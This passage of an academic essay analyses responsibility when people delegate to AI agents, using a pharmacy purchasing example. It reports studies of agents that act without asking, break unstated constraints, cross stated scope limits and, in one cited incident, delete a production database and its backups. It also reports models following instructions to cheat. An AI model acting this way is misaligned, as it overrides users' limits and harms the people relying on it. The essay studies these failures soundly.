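### Goals that leave something out

A system that correctly infers the manager's intent might still pursue only the part of it that someone wrote into its goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but names only some of them in the system's goal. Resources are limited, so the system eventually cannot increase one feature without reducing another.

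"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the system settles into a final state, every feature the person left out will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the person named. It would then score better, so it could not have been in its final state.

Suppose the pharmacy has 100 staff hours a month to divide between finding low prices and checking suppliers. The manager needs both, so we can measure the value of a split to her by multiplying the hours spent on each. She starts with 20 hours on prices and 80 on checks, and tells the system to lower prices.

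| Hours on prices | Hours on checks | Worth to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing makes the system stop at 50 hours. But until then the manager really is better off, so if she reviews the system in its first few months, she will find it doing well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example about recommending online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two she names, the total eventually falls below where it started.

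The paper also establishes when the loss has no limit. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and an unnamed feature must be able to fall far enough. In the pharmacy example, the loss stops when no hours are left for checks.

One remedy is for the system to leave unchanged everything the person did not name. Any improvement in the named features is then a real improvement. At the pharmacy, this would prevent the harm but also the benefit, because every extra hour spent on prices has to come from checks. It also requires the system to recognise what to leave alone. The other remedy is for the person to revise the goal regularly and name whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly relative to how often the person reviews it. A manager who reviewed the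 division of hours monthly could stop the system at 50.

Adding the missing features is not always enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small reward for a useful step towards a goal makes a system stay at that step. If designers rewarded the purchasing system a little for each price quote, because quotes usually lead to good purchases, it might earn the most reward by collecting quotes forever and buying nothing.

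### Whether agents ask before they act

A mistake about the intent matters less if the system asks before doing anything that cannot be undone. In 2026, several groups measured how often agents based on language models ask first.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, and removed or blurred part of the instructions. They tested five models (two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its messages. The agents got no replies to their questions. To estimate what replies would have achieved, Huang and colleagues substituted the same agents' results on the full instructions.

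| Missing from the instructions | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both | Both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, the agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. They finished as often as before when the constraints were missing, but nearly always broke one. The agents seldom asked about constraints, so answering their questions would hardly have helped. It is a little unfair to hold the 4.7% against them, because nobody can be expected to follow an arbitrary rule that nobody has mentioned. But a careful employee would assume some of these rules, such as not opening protected credentials.

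How often agents asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness. Across all six kinds of incomplete instruction, they asked in 26.6% of runs under one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the others.

The uncertified purchase is closer to the tasks in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where acting on the wrong thing can do real damage. The paper tested agents on 2,208 instructions for maintaining software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, without asking a user to confirm each action. The agents used three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, the first two of them small. In 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Among runs in which the agent acted, the figure was 55.8% to 67.8%.

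When an instruction identified its target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and safe, compared with only 8.6% when a phrase like "the old one" matched several things. The agents still acted in 59.5% of the ambiguous runs, compared with 70.9% when the target was clear. DeepSeek-v4 asked for clarification in 1.7% of runs, the lowest rate, and Haiku in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, asked in 44.5%, the highest.

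The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could do a lot of damage (64.0% of runs) as when it could do little (65.5%). Under the ask-or-act rule, higher stakes should make a system ask more. If an unwanted purchase cost the manager 300 instead of 30, the purchasing system should ask at any p up to 0.997 instead of 0.967. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording and compared only two levels of damage, which may have understated the effect, but all five combinations of model and harness showed the same lack of response.

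Agents overstep their limits much less often when told what those limits are. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four coding products on harmless tasks. Claude Code went beyond what it was allowed to do in 17.1% of runs when the instructions didn't state those limits, and in none when they did.

An agent may cross a stated limit if it cannot reach its goal otherwise. *ScopeBench* (2026) puts eight models in this position in security tests and estimates that they crossed the user's stated boundary in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, with wide differences even between models of very similar ability. The agents had been told the limit, so the violations came more from putting the goal ahead of the user's instruction than from misunderstanding it.

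An agent that never went beyond its literal instructions would leave out some steps that users want. *OverAct* (2026) classes any tool use that the user did not literally request as excess. The share of these extra steps that the user would not have wanted was 93.3% after a precise request and 63.9% after a vague one. Agents can also ask for too much guidance. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied often requested detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act on their own.

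### Who could have noticed

None of these papers measures who deserves blame. In the table below, we apply the tests from the earlier sections: whether a party had the power to prevent the harm, whether it knew how, and how much it raised the risk. The developer is whoever built the system, and the deployer is the organisation that put it to use, here the company that owns the pharmacy.

| What failed | Who could have detected it | Where responsibility falls |
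|---|---|---|
| The system is too sure of what the principal wants | The developer, by checking estimates against a sample of answers | The developer, and the deployer if it ignored complaints |
| The system rules out the true intent | The developer, if the cause is a coding error; nobody, if no one had thought of that intent | The developer, or nobody |
| The human model is wrong | The developer, by testing it on people whose intent is known in some other way; nobody, from behaviour alone | The developer, if she did no such test; otherwise nobody |
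| The principal's answer is mistaken, out of date or untrue | The principal; the deployer, if the question left out important facts or anyone could answer it | Whichever of them could have corrected it |
| The goal leaves out something the principal values | The principal, by looking at results that the goal does not mention | The principal, and the developer if the system hid those results |
| The system acts without asking | The developer and the deployer, by trying incomplete instructions before use | The developer for how the system behaves, and the deployer for letting it act unconfirmed |

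The principal appears in only two rows. She is the most likely to suffer from the system's mistakes, but she sees only her own orders and usually cannot look inside the system. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, similarly argue that users in general may be badly placed to judge whether an agent has a defect, and unable to change it if they find one.

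She is in a better position when the goal is incomplete, because she knows what she cares about and can see whether anyone still checks the suppliers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a perfect reward function is routinely impossible, so she should expect to have left something out even if she cannot say what. It is hard to excuse her if she sets a goal and never looks at the results again. But if she reviewed the system when the hours stood at 50 and 50 and reasonably concluded that it was working, a later fall might not be her fault until the next review was due.

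Where the table lists "nobody", there may be a responsibility gap. But a human buyer who misread the manager's habits in good faith might not have been to blame either. If so, by Himmelreich's substitution test, the patients have suffered bad luck and the machine has not created a gap.

### The advantage of hindsight

A developer could object that the table makes every failure look detectable because we already know what failed. Once the pharmacy has bought the wrong drug, it is obvious that someone should have asked about certification. Beforehand, certification was one of thousands of things a manager might have cared about, and testing for all of them would have cost more than the system was worth.

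We can quantify this using the check of ten purchases. Suppose the developer would have made the system ask first if two or more managers objected. If the true acceptance rate is 70%, skipping the check raises the probability of an unwanted purchase on a later order from about 0.045 to 0.3, an increase of 0.255. But this assumes that the system was overconfident, which the developer did not know. If she reasonably thought there was a 10% chance that it was, skipping the check raised the probability by only about 0.026 by her own estimate. Someone who judges her after the harm and forgets her uncertainty will think she was about ten times more blameworthy than she was.

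The objection is weaker against checks that do not require anyone to guess what will go wrong. The developer could have sampled ten purchases and asked whether the managers objected without having thought of certification. A deployer can also require confirmation before an irreversible action without knowing which constraint is missing. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test system, deleted the company's production database and the backups. Requiring confirmation before any deletion would have given someone a chance to stop it, though only if that person read the request.

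The objection is strongest for a human model that fails in a way nobody had described, or for a value the principal discovered only after losing it. A developer who ran reasonable checks and missed such a failure has a good excuse. But what counts as reasonable changes as researchers publish results. In 2020 a pharmacy could have said it expected an agent to ask about rules it had not been given. A pharmacy that says this after the measurements of 2026 will have to explain why it expected its own agent to be different.

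## How people delegate to machines and assign blame

In the cases so far, the principal delegated to get a better or cheaper decision, and she usually wanted the system to understand her. But a manager might also delegate a choice to someone else because she expects people to blame her less for the result, and she might prefer not to say exactly what she wants.

### Shifting the blame to another person

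Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested the first of these motives on students in Zurich, with no machines involved. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could split the points equally or choose an unfair split, which gave nine each to A and B and one each to the two recipients. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards one recipient, drawn at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. All the recipients had decided in advance how many points to take in each situation.

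The main version had 144 players. In another version, with 132 players, A could pass the choice only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split with a known probability of 0.4.

| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated to B, who chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to B, who chose the equal split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
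| A chose the unfair split when a die was available | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated to the die, which gave the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to B therefore spared A most of the punishment. The A players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when the recipients could punish them and only 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When another 96 students played ten rounds, the recipients did not punish delegating players more harshly over time, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

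Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed the usual reasons to delegate. B had no special knowledge and gained as much as A from the unfair split. This isolates the wish to avoid punishment as a motive for delegating, but it does not show how people would treat a manager who also had a good reason to delegate.

### How much of the blame moves

A and B could each have guaranteed an equal split, so after A delegates and B chooses unfairly, both are counterfactually responsible. To compare the penalties, we also need a degree of responsibility, which we can measure by how much A's choice raises the probability of the unfair split. Leaving cost aside, choosing that split raises its probability from 0 to 1. Delegating to B raises it from 0 to about 0.34, the average guess when Bartling and Fischbacher asked other students how often B players would be unfair. A's penalty after delegating to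 B was 31% of the penalty for choosing unfairly, close to that figure. Delegating to the die raised the probability only slightly more, to 0.4, yet A's penalty was 64% of the penalty for choosing unfairly. The recipients evidently cared whether there was another person to blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure that allows for this. It starts with the probability of the unfair split before anyone moved, estimated from how people usually play, and divides responsibility among the people whose moves raised that probability, assigning none to chance. The students' average guesses imply a starting probability of about 0.36. Passing the choice to B lowers it to 0.34, so A bears no responsibility, and B, who then raises it to 1 by choosing the unfair split, bears all of it. The measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of intention and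 21% for one based on the outcome alone.

It would be a poor standard for deciding who is really responsible, because it compares A with what people usually do instead of with what A could have done. If most managers bought uncertified drugs half the time, a manager could delegate her purchasing to a buyer who did the same and, by this standard, bear no responsibility for the result. The recipients did not excuse A entirely, since they took more points from an A who had delegated than from a B who had no choice.

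They also punished A for bad luck, deducting about five times as many points when B chose unfairly as when B chose fairly, although A had made the same decision in both cases.

Delegating to a learned system should protect a manager from blame well if observers treat the system like player B, and less well if they treat it like the die.

### Asking for dishonesty without describing it

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could cheat by delegating to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls that added up to 35 and earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

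| Method | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The number for each of the ten rolls | about 95% |
| Rules | What the program should report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Examples | Which data to train the program on: honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
| Goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

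In a second study, the researchers let 596 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she could ask for profit and let the program work out the false reports. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest, and that the dial made it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way.

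The 15% figure includes only people who chose the most accurate of the seven settings, so someone who moved the dial one notch away from it counted as a partial cheat. The main results also held in a comparison of the reported totals. Participants may have read the label "maximize profit" on the dial as permission to do so. The stakes were tiny, and any dishonest gains came only from the experimenters' budget.

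### When the principal would rather not be asked

The researchers assigned the methods at random, so each group should have contained about the same number of people willing to cheat. Participants' requests depended on how they had to make them. This is a problem for the assistance game, in which the principal's intent is fixed before she says anything and she benefits from conveying it. A participant who set the dial to profit gained from lies she had never described, and she might not have asked for them if she'd had to describe them.

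To see how this affects the case for asking questions, suppose the pharmacy manager values the uncertified drug at 10 but would lose 12 by saying she wants it, because she would have to admit it to herself and leave a record.

- If the system buys the drug without asking, she gains 10.
- If it asks and she says yes, she loses 2.
- If it asks and she says no, it buys the certified drug and she gains 0.

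She will say no, and the system will wrongly conclude that she objects to uncertified supply. A system that understood her perfectly would buy the drug without asking, leaving her free to say she had never approved it. In the earlier calculation, asking was worthwhile because the manager herself benefited. Here, asking protects the patients at her expense, so somebody else, such as her employer, would have to insist on it.

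If she knew where "lowest cost" would lead and could have stopped it, she meets the formal tests' conditions of power and knowledge, and being vague does not excuse her. Vagueness still helps her by hiding what she knew, because her instruction is word for word the same as that of a manager who had never thought about certification. Judging both managers by what a reasonable manager would have foreseen removes much of this advantage, though it is hard on the one who was merely thoughtless.

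The pharmacy could also make her tick a box to allow or forbid uncertified suppliers. Köbis and colleagues similarly recommend against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. Explicit choices would not stop everyone, since about a quarter of the participants who had to write rules still cheated. That was five times the share among those who reported the rolls themselves, a result the researchers had not expected.

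### Agents that refuse

In a third study, 390 principals each wrote two sets of instructions in ordinary language, one for a human agent and one for a language model. The principals classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. There was no evidence that principals asked for more cheating from the machine than from the person. The dial's effect therefore seems to come from how principals gave their instructions, and not simply from a machine receiving them.

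However, the models followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people and several models, then repeated the experiment with a task in which participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. In the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

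The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates may well be out of date. The most effective safeguard was to end the principal's instruction with a flat ban on misreporting the rolls. A ban like this works only if someone has foreseen the particular form of cheating.

A principal may not need to give an instruction to get dishonest reports, because she can choose a dishonest agent. In another study, principals picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. If the pharmacy manager chose her purchasing system because it found suspiciously cheap drugs in a sales demonstration, we could learn little about what she wanted from her written instructions.

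### Bringing in an AI to share the responsibility

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% did it anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of automation.

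They conclude that involving the AI made selfishness feel easier. But participants chose whether to involve it, so those who had already decided to give little may have been more likely to do so. Against this explanation, prosocial participants, whom we would expect to give more, involved the AI more often than selfish ones did.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let evaluators pay to punish real decision-makers who had received advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. Evaluators punished selfish choices less after selfish advice and more after generous advice. They thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a person, but did not punish them differently. This suggests that selfish advice from an AI reduces punishment about as much as the same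 advice from a person. The study tested advice, which differs from delegation because the person advised still makes the final choice.

People do not always delegate to machines for selfish reasons, and the results are not always selfish. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments with a game in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Playing through programmed agents helped groups succeed, but most participants still said they would rather play for themselves. In Köbis and colleagues' later studies, 74% of the principals also said they would rather do the task themselves, including most of those who had cheated.

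### The same act by a person and by a machine

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which people in the UK and the US judged fictional stories about a user, an AI system and a bank theft. Each study had between 50 and about 160 participants, who rated every party from 0 to 100. In one story, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, she told it only to make money, and it chose to hack. In a further study, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

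| Part in the theft | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked for money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human 20 to 40 points more than the AI for playing the same part. The ratings come from different groups of participants, and swapping the roles also changed who the other party was. Part of the difference may be reasonable. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free than a person to refuse an order, which would give it less control. This explains the second row better than the last, where the AI had chosen the crime itself.

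The ratings did not simply follow counterfactual power either. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without her contribution as without the AI's, yet they gave her 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When she asked only for money, most of the blame moved to the AI. Participants explaining their ratings of that story most often mentioned intention and foreseeability, followed by autonomy and norm violations.

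They therefore treated the AI more like player B than like a die, and they blamed a user who gave a vague instruction far less than one who ordered the theft. But the story presented the first user's goal as innocent. Carro and Lagnado did not test the case that matters most here, in which a user suspects what the AI will do and keeps her instruction vague for that reason.

Participants also blamed the user less when the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. Her blame rating fell from 50 to 28, although her conduct was the same. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less.

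Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user as well, most clearly when she had asked only for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. Participants judged the developer about equally whether it had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway or had not tested at all. This fits the view that ignorance is a weak excuse for someone who could easily have found out.

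Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame humans or machines more. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the systems more than the humans, while an earlier study that Leib and colleagues cite found that people blamed humans more for mistakes with moral consequences. Results from a story about bank theft may therefore not apply to a pharmacy.

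### Judging a shared drive

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested counterfactual power more directly in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. They showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The person knew about road closures, the AI knew about congestion, and neither knew about accidents. Once on each journey, the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decided.

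The journeys came in pairs with identical events, but the opposite decision would have got the car there on time in only one of each pair. Participants rated the person's responsibility only 6.5 points out of 100 higher when the other decision would have worked (95% interval: −0.8 to 13.8). In the pairs that Tsirtsis and colleagues illustrate, the only difference was whether certain roads were congested, which the person did not know at the start. A small effect is therefore roughly what we would expect if participants cared about what the person knew as well as what she could have done.

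They also held her more responsible when her decision was a poor one given what she believed at the time, which is closer to the degree of blameworthiness. Their average ratings of her had a correlation of 0.83 with a model that combined how likely she was to make the opposite decision, given her beliefs, and whether that decision would have worked. For the AI, driving time alone predicted the average ratings better, although none of the formal tests include it. The correlation was 0.96, but these ratings varied little.

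Participants disagreed a good deal, which doesn't show in the averages. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the models to each participant separately, time at the wheel best predicted the human-responsibility ratings of 21 of the 50. The combined model, which did best overall, was the best predictor for only three.

### From blame to responsibility

Such findings do not settle who is responsible, because a majority can be wrong, and some of the judgments look like mistakes. It is hard to see why a user should be less to blame because the software she used had two parts instead of one. How to interpret other judgments depends on whether learned systems can bear responsibility. If they can, people may be too lenient towards the AI that chose to rob a bank. If they cannot, participants were wrong to give it 74 points of blame, or any at all, unless they meant only that it was defective.

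The experiments matter to philosophers because the formal tests also depend on judgments about cases. Naumov and Tao reject the verdict that Bob is responsible for drawing the wrong straw because that verdict seems wrong, and Frankfurt's argument depends on our agreeing that Jones is responsible. If ordinary people's judgments shift with irrelevant details of a story, philosophers need some reason to think that their own do not. I think the experiments are most useful here as a warning against basing a definition on a single example.

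They are better evidence about incentives. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, 40% of the B players who had to choose picked the unfair split. Suppose recipients had taken 4.27 points from A in those cases, as they did when A chose the unfair split directly, and everyone had otherwise behaved the same. Delegating would then have earned A about 4.75 points instead of 5.93, slightly less than choosing the equal split. That would have removed the financial reason to delegate, whether or not A deserved the full penalty.

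## Chains and loops of people and systems

The pharmacy manager has so far dealt with a single purchasing system, but other parties are usually involved between her instruction and the drug's arrival. The developer builds the purchasing system on a language model that another company trained. The deployer decides what the manager can see and change. The system may pass part of the job to another firm's sourcing agent, which may pass part of it on again. Gabison and Xian find that firms selling such agents mostly get their models from other companies or adapt open-source ones. If an uncertified drug arrives, several of these parties, or none of them, may have been able to prevent it.

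### When several parties are responsible

Each extra party that can block a decision is another that could have prevented it, so long chains are prone to diffusion of responsibility. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives an example from American lawmaking in which Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are counterfactually responsible for the bill's failure.

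Naumov and Tao prove two theorems about procedures that avoid this:

- If no outcome ever has two responsible parties, every path contains a node with a dictator, who can secure any of the possible outcomes.
- If there are also only two parties, one of them is a dictator from the start.

The theorems cover finite procedures in which the parties act one at a time, each party sees every earlier move, and nothing happens at random. Any party can be responsible, and the theorems apply to all outcomes, good or bad.

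To prove the first theorem, Naumov and Tao remove redundant moves, such as those with only one option. The last party to act on any path then still has at least two outcomes to choose from, so she is responsible for whichever one occurs. Suppose she cannot choose some outcome X that can occur elsewhere in the tree. Then at some point a party had a choice between a branch where X could still occur and one where it could not, and so could have ruled X out. Naumov and Tao show that on the branch where X can occur, a different party can make the final choice of X and could also have ruled it out. X therefore has two responsible parties, which contradicts the assumption. So every last mover can choose any outcome, which makes her a dictator.

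With two parties, we can treat the procedure as a race to become dictator. In a finite game that one of two players must win, one player always has a winning strategy, so that player can settle the outcome from the start.

Three parties can avoid both diffusion of responsibility and a dictator at the start. In Naumov and Tao's example, a colonial Assembly passes a bill and sends it to either the King, whose decision is final, or the Governor, who can return it to the Assembly for a final vote or forward it to the King. Nobody can settle the matter at the start, and only the party that decides last is responsible. The Governor is never responsible, though his choice may determine who decides. Naumov and Tao conclude that some diffusion is unavoidable when each party "meaningfully contributes", but this is true only if choosing the decision-maker does not count as a meaningful contribution.

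Under the theorem's conditions, a procedure without diffusion also has no gap, because a dictator is always responsible for what happens. Every outcome then has exactly one responsible party, but this may not justify giving one party that much control. For example, the two Minuteman officers share responsibility for a launch, but few people would prefer to give one officer both keys.

Two of the conditions limit what we can conclude from the theorem about delegation to machines. One is that every outcome counts, good or bad. In Montana's clemency procedure, the board and the governor can share responsibility for freeing a prisoner but never for keeping him in prison, even though the path on which the board refuses has no dictator. A designer who wants to avoid shared blame but does not mind shared credit therefore has more options than the theorem suggests.

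The other condition is that any party, including software, can be responsible. If only humans can be, a company can avoid diffusion by letting software decide everything. No outcome then has two responsible humans, and no human is a dictator, but this creates a gap because no human is responsible.

### Checking a large procedure

A deployer could check a procedure for responsibility gaps and diffusion before using it, but thirty parties with two options each already produce over a billion possible paths.

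Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a compact formula describes the procedure and each party acts once in a fixed order, checking for gaps is Π₃-complete and checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. The subscripts count alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", so the condition for having no gap has three layers and the condition for having no diffusion has two. A procedure has no gap if, for every harmful path, there is a party with an action that would have prevented the harm for every later choice by the others. It has no diffusion if, for every harmful path and every pair of actions that two parties might have taken instead, there is some later behaviour by the others that would have stopped one of those actions from preventing the harm.

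Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for both faults together is Π₂-complete, which is, surprisingly, easier than checking for the harder fault alone. A designer who insists on exactly one responsible party for each harm therefore faces a computationally easier problem than one who will accept one or more.

On standard assumptions, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every procedure, but a particular pharmacy's procedure may still be easy to check. A designer can also avoid the search by ensuring that one person always acts last, knows what the others have done and can still choose either outcome. There is then no gap, however many parties acted before her. The problem is simpler after an accident because investigators know what everyone did, but they still have to ask, for each party, whether some other action would have prevented the harm whatever the later parties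 did.

### Dividing the blame

When several parties are responsible, people often want to know how much of the blame belongs to each. Counterfactual responsibility is not divided into shares, so apportioning blame requires another method. The best known is the Shapley value, which gives each party its average marginal contribution.

Suppose there was a 40% chance that the purchasing system would buy an uncertified drug. Three parties could have reduced it:

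- The manager could have imposed a certified-only rule. The system would have obeyed it three times out of four, which lowers the chance to 10%.
- The developer could have made the system ask before using an uncertified supplier, and the deployer could have connected its questions to the manager's screen. Either step alone does nothing. Together they lower the chance to 16%.
- If all three had acted, the chance would have been 4%.

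We add the precautions one at a time, in every possible order, and record how many percentage points each removes when its turn comes.

| Order | Developer | Deployer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, manager | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Developer, manager, deployer | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Deployer, developer, manager | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Deployer, manager, developer | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Manager, developer, deployer | 0 | 6 | 30 |
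| Manager, deployer, developer | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The shares add up to the 36 points of risk that the three parties could have removed. Nobody could have avoided the other 4 points. The calculation treats the system as part of the situation, not as a party, so it assigns no share to something that may be unable to bear responsibility.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several methods of attributing blame among parties who act repeatedly towards a shared goal. It shows that assigning blame by the Shapley value can fail to reward a party for improving its own conduct.

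We can see how by leaving the manager out. Suppose the developer can build either the questions or a crude filter, and the filter lowers the chance from 40% to 30% whatever the deployer does. The deployer has not connected the questions. If the developer built the questions anyway, it could have lowered the chance by 10 points alone by choosing the filter. The deployer could have lowered it by 24 points alone, and the two together could not have lowered it by more than 24. The developer's share is 5 points and the deployer's is 19.

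If the developer built the filter instead, the chance is 30%. Neither party could have lowered it alone, but together they could have reached 16%, so each gets half of the 14-point difference. The developer's share rises from 5 to 7 points, although its choice made the patients safer, because adapting to a careless partner left it unprepared for a careful one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues find that another method, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame in total. Their own method avoids both faults but leaves some of the avoidable loss unassigned.

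The Shapley value also depends on how we count the parties. Suppose the developer is two firms, one that trains the model and one that builds the product, and the questions work only if both do their part. The manager's share then rises from 24 to 25.5, the deployer's falls from 6 to 3.5, and the two firms get 3.5 each, even though nobody has behaved differently.

Finally, the calculation ignores what the parties knew and what their precautions would have cost. We could replace the true probabilities with reasonable beliefs, as the degree of blameworthiness does, but we still would not know whose job it was to take a precaution. If the deployer had promised in its contract to connect the questions, most people would blame it more than a quarter as much as they blamed the manager.

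### The accountability horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue that no acceptable division of responsibility exists above a certain level of autonomy. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and learned systems react to one another. For example, a forecasting system predicts demand, a purchasing system places orders to meet it, and the manager's corrections to those orders feed into the next forecast.

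They require a division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** Only a party whose action affected the probability of the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability bound.** A party's share is no greater than the probability it could have given the outcome, knowing what it knew and what it was going to do.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one party's share reaches some minimum.
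4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

Each system gets an autonomy score, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how much uncertainty about its beliefs remains once we know the supervisor's. Let a be the lowest score of any system in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that nobody in the loop can give certain outcomes, those that only the loop's members affect, a probability above 1 − a. By the second axiom, n parties can then have shares of at most n(1 − a) in total. Completeness requires at least 1, which is impossible if a is greater than

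1 − 1/n.

They call this threshold the accountability horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.667. If the autonomy score is 0.8, each party's share is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.6, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. In their examples, a hospital's loop of three scores 0.175, well below the threshold, and a trading firm's scores 0.621, just below it.

The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the claim that nobody can give the outcome a probability above 1 − a. The proof limits how much information a party has about the outcome and then applies the same limit to the party's probability, but the second limit does not follow from the first. Someone who knows nothing about today's weather in Cairo can still be 95% confident that it is not raining there.

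The same thing can happen inside a loop of three with an autonomy score of about 0.8. Suppose the manager works with two purchasing systems, and all three influence one another only very slightly. In 80% of weeks, each system places an uncertified order that she would not have approved, for reasons almost unrelated to what she believes or what the other system does. The outcome is that at least one uncertified order goes out that week. Even if she places none herself, she can give this a probability of about

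1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

The supposed limit is 0.2. A system that places an uncertified order makes the outcome certain, and one that does not can still give the outcome a probability of about 0.8. The limits on the three shares therefore add up to at least 2.56. Equal shares of one third would satisfy all four axioms, provided that the minimum in the third axiom is no higher than one third.

An inequality in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix does allow for this by limiting a party's probability to the overall probability of the outcome plus a term for the party's information. But they then drop the overall probability from the argument without explanation. If they had kept it, the limit would be low only for outcomes that are unlikely overall.

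For unlikely outcomes, however, the second and fourth axioms can conflict without any loop or learned system. Suppose the manager is the only party considered, and she buys a bad batch by hand from the supplier with 5% contamination. Her share can be at most 0.05, so 0.95 is unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon, and that procedures without loops are safe at any level of autonomy. To prove the first claim, they assume that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1. They base this assumption on a legal test of causation, which does not concern what anyone could predict.

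So a full division of responsibility may be possible above the horizon and impossible below it. Under these axioms, that depends on how predictable the outcome was to the parties who affected it. Autonomy may reduce predictability, but an autonomous system that nearly always does the same unwelcome thing is still easy to predict.

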